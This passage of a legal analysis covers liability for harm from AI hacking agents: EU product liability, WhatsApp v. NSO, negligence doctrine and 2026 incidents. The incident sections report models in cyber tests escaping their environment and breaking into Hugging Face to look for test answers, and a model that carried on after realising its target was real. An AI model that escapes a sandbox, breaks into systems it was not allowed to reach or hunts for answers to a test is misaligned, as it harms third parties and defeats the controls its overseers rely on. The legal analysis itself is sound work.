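In the clinic's case, the Directive doesn't cover the volunteer, because the volunteer charged nothing and collected no data. If the volunteer had sold the agent, the Directive would have applied, but the clinic still couldn't have claimed for its professional records or its week of lost income.

The patients are natural persons, but the criminal copied their records rather than destroying them. The patients may have a data protection claim against the clinic if its security was poor, which would make the clinic pay for the attack twice. A patient who developed a diagnosed illness because of the leak would have suffered the kind of damage that product liability covers. Even if the tool's publisher had been commercial, that patient would have had to persuade a court that an agent that obeyed its user was defective, and would probably have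 failed.

The patient might do better suing the maker of commercial software that the clinic used. If the criminal got in through a flaw in that software, it may have been defective, and its maker couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal. The Directive therefore puts more pressure on companies whose products have exploitable flaws than on companies that make hacking tools.

The family's claim is much stronger. The photographs were private and there was no other copy. The hosted agent is a product, and the company is its manufacturer, because it sells the agent as its own service and is responsible for the volunteer's free code inside it. The agent was very likely defective, because it was supposed to stay on the accountants' network and didn't. If the company disputes this, the family can ask for the logs.

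The company has a few defences, mostly weak ones. The accountants' form authorised a test of their own network, but they could not give permission to test the family's drive. If the accountants entered the wrong range of addresses, their mistake doesn't reduce what the company owes the family, as long as the agent was also defective. A court might reduce the amount if the family was negligent, for example by leaving the drive open to the network without a password or ignoring updates for it. If the drive had a security flaw that its maker should have fixed, the family could sue that maker as well.

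The family may receive disappointingly little. If a specialist charges €900 to recover the pictures, the company would owe all of it. If nobody can recover them, the family's loss is mainly sentimental, and the Directive leaves compensation for that to national law. German law generally allows compensation for non-material harm only in cases that a statute lists, such as injury to a person's body or health, and lost photographs are not among them. A family in Germany could then win its case and receive little more than the cost of the failed recovery attempt.

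If the company is based outside the EU, the family also needs someone to collect from. The Directive lets victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's official representative in the EU, but an online service may have neither. The accountants are not importers, since they used the agent but did not supply it to anyone. The family might then have to enforce its judgment in the company's home country, which could easily cost more than €900.

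## Civil claims after break-ins: WhatsApp v. NSO Group and the AI agents of July 2026

Companies can't claim under the EU's product liability rules, so a hacked business has to rely on older law for compensation. In the United States, it has three main options. It can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prosecutors also use to bring criminal charges. It can sue for breach of contract if it had an agreement with the other side, or for negligence if a stranger's carelessness harmed it. WhatsApp used the first two to win its case against the spyware maker NSO Group. The question of negligence became urgent in July 2026, when two AI laboratories admitted that their models had broken into other organisations.

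### How WhatsApp won

NSO's product, Pegasus, lets government customers spy on people through their phones. In October 2019 WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO for using WhatsApp's system to send the spyware to about 1,400 devices. It claimed that NSO had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent, and had breached WhatsApp's terms of service. It also claimed trespass to chattels, which means interfering with movable property, in this case servers, but Judge Phyllis Hamilton dismissed that claim early on.

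In December 2024 Hamilton found NSO liable on the other three claims without a trial, because she saw no real dispute about the important facts. Her order, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), focuses on how NSO used WhatsApp's servers. NSO had built a modified version of the WhatsApp app, which sent files that led to the installation of Pegasus. Because anyone with an account may send messages, Hamilton treated NSO as a user that had exceeded its permission rather than an intruder that had none.

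NSO objected that its messages had passed through the servers like anyone else's, and that any information came from the victims' phones. The Act's definition of exceeding one's access refers to information in "the computer" a person entered, but the offence covers information from "any" protected computer, and the two sides argued over which wording should prevail. Hamilton didn't have to choose, because NSO's program had also used WhatsApp's servers to gather technical details about each phone that an ordinary user couldn't get. After WhatsApp fixed the weakness, NSO redesigned Pegasus to evade detection, which Hamilton took as proof of intent.

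The contract claim was simpler. WhatsApp's terms forbid users to reverse engineer the app or send harmful code through it. NSO said there was no evidence that it had accepted the terms, but nobody can open an account without accepting them. NSO had also refused to hand over information about the phones it used to open accounts.

NSO also hurt its defence by making its source code available only to Israeli citizens in Israel. As a penalty, Hamilton treated NSO's use of WhatsApp's servers in California as deliberate, which supported both her power to hear the case and the claim under California law.

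### Publishing without taking part

Much of this liability came from NSO's own actions. It opened accounts, reverse-engineered the app, sent messages through WhatsApp's servers and adapted when WhatsApp tried to stop it. The volunteer in the invented case did nothing like this to the dental clinic.

NSO argued that its government customers, rather than NSO, operated Pegasus. Hamilton answered briefly that the Act's conspiracy provision covers this. A maker therefore can't assume it is safe just because a customer launches the attack. But conspiracy requires an agreement, and NSO's customers paid it to supply and maintain the tools for the intrusions, whereas a stranger who downloads free code agrees only to a licence.

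Even some careful authors could face the contract claim. Someone who tests an agent on a live online service has probably accepted that service's terms and may well be breaking them. Testing on their own machines avoids the problem. WhatsApp also invoked the Act's ban on trafficking in passwords and similar information, but Hamilton didn't consider it because it wasn't in the original complaint. A tool that came with working stolen passwords might fall under that ban even if its author never used them.

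The Act bars civil suits under it for the negligent design or manufacture of software. This provision played no part in the NSO case, but it helps other publishers, because a victim who thinks an agent's author was merely careless has to sue under another law.

WhatsApp was also an unusually strong plaintiff. It was based in California, had a contract with the defendant and could afford years of litigation. Hamilton noted that other judges had dismissed three suits by individuals who said Pegasus had targeted them, largely because the plaintiffs were foreigners. An appeals court has since revived the one brought by journalists in El Salvador.

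### Four million dollars and an injunction

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp just over $444,000 in compensation, as SecurityWeek reports, and about $167 million in punitive damages, meant to punish NSO. In October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages from about 376 times the compensation to exactly nine times, or $4,002,471. American courts rarely allow a higher ratio unless the conduct was especially bad. According to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, Hamilton said there had not been enough cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", though later courts might.

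The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). That amount is more like a business expense than a deterrent for a company that sells spyware to governments.

Hamilton's permanent injunction probably matters more. It bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, and NSO told the court that the order would put the whole company at risk. But it doesn't cover Meta's other products or bind NSO's customers. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend it during NSO's appeal.

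The appeal challenges the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief in May arguing that companies that help deploy spyware can be liable under the Act. MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reports that NSO was still filing arguments in August.

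Victims who sue toolmakers may have to choose between proving their case and protecting their defences, even when enforcing a judgment they have already won. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. A Meta investigator had found 23 new accounts with signs of NSO testing, but WhatsApp wouldn't explain in detail how it had found them, because spyware makers could learn from the answer. Hamilton refused the request in October, saying that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern about disclosure.

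### Two laboratories' tests go wrong

The law WhatsApp used against NSO is much harder to use against the AI companies whose models attacked outsiders in 2026, because NSO meant to break in and those companies did not.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company had told the police but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. According to Cohen and colleagues, the intrusion involved about 17,000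 actions in less than two days.

The most damaging fact for OpenAI came out in August, when the company admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what the May incident meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. The break-in at Hugging Face began within a week.

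OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environment. The worst intrusion reached passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. An older model realised its target was real and carried on, while the newest model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

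None of the victims Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. Meta later said that one of its models had also hacked a company after a mistake by Irregular, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins as differing in gravity, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that they came from different failures of control. OpenAI's models got past a barrier the company had built, and OpenAI had some warning that they could. Anthropic's models went through a connection nobody had checked. A plaintiff would therefore accuse OpenAI of ignoring a warning and Anthropic of skipping an ordinary precaution.

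### Intent when nobody gave the order

Most offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intentional access, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could still be liable through the offence of recklessly causing damage. They say that running a highly capable model on a hacking task, without safeguards and with some route to the internet, could amount to disregarding a known risk.

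The argument for liability relies on two older cases, neither of which required the defendant to have intended the damage. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread through university and military computers and did far more damage than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction. In 2021 a judge in Georgia let a driver sue Porsche over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged the car's system.

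But Morris and Porsche both intended the access, which even the recklessness offence requires. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to the cars. OpenAI built a barrier to stop its models from reaching anyone else, so it is hard to say that it intended them to get in. The two precedents would fit better if a company saw its agent inside a stranger's system and let it continue.

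The case is harder when a user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills. Alston & Bird, the law firm quoted earlier on intent, think a court might then ask whether the break-in was a foreseeable result of the instruction. In an example from Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an Australian asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user probably never thought about how the agent would get the place.

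Courts have been reluctant to extend the Act. On 5 August 2026 an appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim under the Act over Perplexity's shopping agent, which undercuts the injunction the trial judge had granted Amazon. The Independent Tribune points out that the agents in that case were acting for human customers. A court could still rule differently on an agent that nobody sent.

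A civil plaintiff must usually also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face could easily do so, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent and that he didn't plan to sue.

### Does a publisher owe strangers anything?

Lawyers interviewed for the Independent Tribune expect most claims over autonomous agents to rest on negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that the failure caused the loss, and that the law compensates for that kind of loss.

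A duty of care is easy to establish against someone who runs an agent, because a person whose own activity creates a risk of physical harm normally owes care to the people it endangers, even strangers. It is harder to establish against someone who publishes an agent, because the danger then comes through other people's choices, and American law generally imposes no duty to control what others do.

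There are exceptions. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced a car off the road and killed its driver, and the court held that the station's own broadcasts had created the danger. A publisher who ran a public contest to hack the most real systems would be in a similar position.

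Courts also recognise negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. The owner can be liable even without charging anything, but only if they had reason to distrust that particular borrower. Someone who posts code on GitHub knows nothing about most of the people who download it, whereas an author who emails the same code to a person asking how to get into a clinic's network has reason to distrust them.

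The closest precedent for open publication concerns guns. In 2001 New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The judges worried about limitless liability, and noted that a gun passed through distributors, dealers and buyers before it reached a criminal. That reasoning would probably protect a volunteer who publishes an AI hacking agent, although the chain is much shorter because the criminal downloads the agent straight from the author's page. An Act of Congress has also given gunmakers special protection from such suits since 2005, and software publishers have no equivalent.

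American publishers can also raise a First Amendment defence, but it has limits. In 1997 an appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it meant to help criminals. Few publishers of hacking agents would concede that, and many have evidence of the opposite intent.

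### What reasonable care would require

Judge Learned Hand put the weighing of burden against danger into a formula in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P₀ and P₁ are the chances of an accident without it and with it, and L is the size of the loss. Judges seldom do the arithmetic, but the comparison is useful.

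Suppose the company that sells the hosted agent runs 10,000 tests a year. Without a limit on targets, one test in 5,000 reaches a system it shouldn't and does $10,000 of damage, for a total of $20,000 a year. If a limit costs $5,000 a year and stops nine in ten of these accidents, it prevents $18,000 of damage, and the company is careless not to use it.

Suppose criminals use a volunteer's free hacking agent to do $2 million of damage a year, and a limit on its targets would stop only one attack in 100 because most criminals would remove it. The limit would still prevent $20,000 of harm a year for perhaps a weekend's work. So even a weak safeguard can be part of reasonable care if it takes little work and the harm is large.

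The missing safeguard's weakness matters at the next stage, where the clinic has to show that the safeguard probably would have prevented its own break-in. If 99 criminals in 100 would have removed it, the clinic can't show this. An author can therefore be careless towards the public as a whole without being liable to any particular victim.

Not publishing at all is a much heavier burden because honest users would lose the tool's benefits, and it prevents less harm if the criminal could have downloaded another agent. A jury might still find it careless to keep releasing a tool after a wave of attacks.

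The laboratories' published accounts make it easier to prove what precautions they could have taken. Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular could have tested every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs in real time. American evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from proving carelessness with repairs a defendant made afterwards, but many courts don't extend this protection to a defendant's report on what went wrong. Companies may respond by publishing less, which would be a pity because other laboratories learned from these two accounts. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment before they remove a safeguard, since the record can help answer a claim of recklessness.

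### Foreseeability

A defendant isn't responsible for harm that no reasonable person would have expected. The victim only has to show that the defendant could have predicted the general kind of attack, not the exact one.

Before July 2026, a laboratory could argue that the risk of a model breaking out of a test was theoretical. The Independent Tribune's lawyers think this defence will weaken as incidents accumulate. It is already weaker for OpenAI, whose own timeline shows that staff had seen unauthorised internet access weeks before. Liability would not require anyone at OpenAI to have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

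Publishers of AI hacking agents have never had a strong argument that they couldn't foresee misuse. People have misused free hacking tools for decades, and a notice asking users to get permission shows that the author had considered that some wouldn't. The notice is still worth including, since a jury may see it as a sign of care. The argument would be weakest for people who kept posting ARTEX after the bank attacks and were then sued over a later attack.

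### The criminal in between

A careless publisher can still argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts used to accept this argument readily, treating a deliberate crime as a new cause that ended the liability of anyone who had acted earlier. Under the modern American rule, the crime doesn't excuse defendants if the risk of that crime is what made their conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its master key at an unattended desk can't escape liability by blaming the burglar who takes it.

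Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to hacking in 2018. Criminals had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used it to claim false tax refunds. The court held that UPMC owed the employees a duty to protect their data and that the hackers' crimes didn't remove that duty.

A victim of an AI hacking agent could argue that misuse is exactly the risk that should have made the agent's author careful. The argument is sound but incomplete, because UPMC employed the victims and demanded their data, while an author has no such relationship with a clinic on the other side of the country. I expect judges who dislike these claims to reject them on the question of duty, which the judge decides, before a jury can hear about causation.

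If an agent goes astray on its own, the company has no criminal to blame. It might argue that the agent made the decision, but California's new law bars that defense.

### Losses that are only money

In negligence cases, courts readily award compensation for injuries and property damage, but they are reluctant to award it for pure economic loss, because one accident can cost thousands of people money. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents from their homes. The businesses could not recover their lost income because the leak hadn't damaged their property.

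This rule is a serious obstacle for most hacked businesses, because investigators' fees, lost customers and a week without trade are all financial losses. A business whose machines no longer work can argue that the attacker damaged property, but American courts disagree about whether losing data counts as physical damage, mostly in insurance disputes. The argument is even weaker if the criminal only copies files.

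The rule has exceptions. The Pennsylvania court allowed the UPMC employees' claim even though their losses were financial, because the duty to protect their data didn't come from a contract. New Jersey allows claims by a particularly identifiable group whom the defendant could have foreseen harming, but the future victims of a hacking tool's users are not an identifiable group.

A business can recover its usual losses from a break-in under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or contract law. NSO had to pay for WhatsApp's investigation and repairs even though WhatsApp's servers weren't broken. But these claims require either intent or a contract, and a negligence claim, which requires only carelessness, often doesn't cover such losses.

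### Why a licence can't bind the victim

The disclaimer in an open-source licence gives the publisher some protection against claims by people who use the software, because they accept the licence as a condition of using it. The clinic never accepted the licence, and a contract can't take away the rights of someone who didn't agree to it.

The Shannon and Strix licences exclude liability only "to you", meaning the person who receives the software under the licence.

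The disclaimer can still affect who pays in the end. If the hosted company had to compensate the family next door, it might want to recover the money from the volunteer whose code it sells. The disclaimer would probably prevent that, because the company took the code under the licence.

### California's law and the American bills

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants from blaming an injury on an AI system's autonomy. They can still raise other defences, including that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the blame.

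AB 316 creates no new duty, so a victim still has to prove carelessness. The law would help the family, whose opponent might argue that the agent acted by itself. It would do little for the clinic, because the volunteer's main defence is that a person chose to commit a crime.

American product liability could help some victims in the meantime. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent was defective if it lacked guardrails, didn't ask for human approval before risky steps, or hadn't been tested against foreseeable misuse. The firm's *Agentic AI Part II* says courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. Strict product liability generally applies only to people in the business of supplying products, so it could apply to the hosted company but not the volunteer. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product, a question the EU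 has settled by statute.

Several American bills would go further:

- California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. For cyberattacks, that meant at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.
- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings.
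- A Rhode Island bill from 2025 would have made developers of very large models strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's federal framework, outlined in December 2025, would put a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users.

The Rhode Island bill fits hacking best because it covers people other than the user, and the victim of a break-in is almost never the user. Blackburn's wording would miss such victims. SB 1047's threshold was so high that none of the known break-ins by AI agents would come near it, and neither it nor the Rhode Island bill covered people who write agents around someone else's model. The AI LEAD Act is the broadest of the four, but a court would have to decide whether a free scaffold without a model is an AI system.

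Axios notes that federal AI legislation is moving slowly, so people who want compensation soon will have to sue under existing law.

### The European Commission's inquiries

European regulators have moved faster than American legislators. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

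By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Neither company meant to test its models on real organisations, so each can argue that it was doing exempt research. The Commission can answer that the conditions were real for the victims. It can also argue, more simply, that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, was already on the market, because OpenAI had begun supplying it to selected partners in June.

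A fine wouldn't compensate any of the victims. The rules at issue apply to companies that develop general-purpose models, so they don't cover the volunteer, who trained no model.

### Suing the volunteer and the company

If both victims in the invented case sued for negligence in the United States, they would meet different obstacles:

| Element | The clinic against the volunteer | The family against the hosted company |
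|---|---|---|
| Duty | Doubtful, because a stranger committed the crime | Yes, because the company ran the agent |
| Breach | Arguable if a cheap safeguard was missing | Likely, since the agent had no effective limit |
| Foreseeability | Easy to show | Easy to show after July 2026 |
| Cause | The criminal would probably have removed any safeguard | Direct, with no criminal involved |
| Kind of loss | Mostly money | Private files, though their value is hard to measure |

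The clinic would probably lose on duty, and even if it didn't, it would have trouble proving cause and loss. Its best chance would be evidence that set the volunteer apart from other authors, such as messages in which the volunteer helped this criminal, or a decision to add features for evading hospital security after reports of attacks on hospitals. If the police found the criminal and the criminal had money, the clinic could easily sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The patients would have a better claim against the clinic than against the volunteer, under reasoning like that in the UPMC case.

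The family should win on liability. The company could try to shift some of the blame to the accountants, if they mistyped an address, or to the family, if the drive had no password. In California, AB 316 would bar it from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Suing the volunteer as well would add little, since the company chose the code, connected the model and decided how to run it.

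The family's compensation would depend on the state. Many American courts refuse to award damages for sentimental value, but some make an exception for items with little other value. In 1963 the Texas Supreme Court allowed a woman to recover for the sentimental value of family heirlooms lost in a fire. A Texas family could argue that its only photographs are similar, and might be awarded considerably more than the cost of a failed attempt to recover them.
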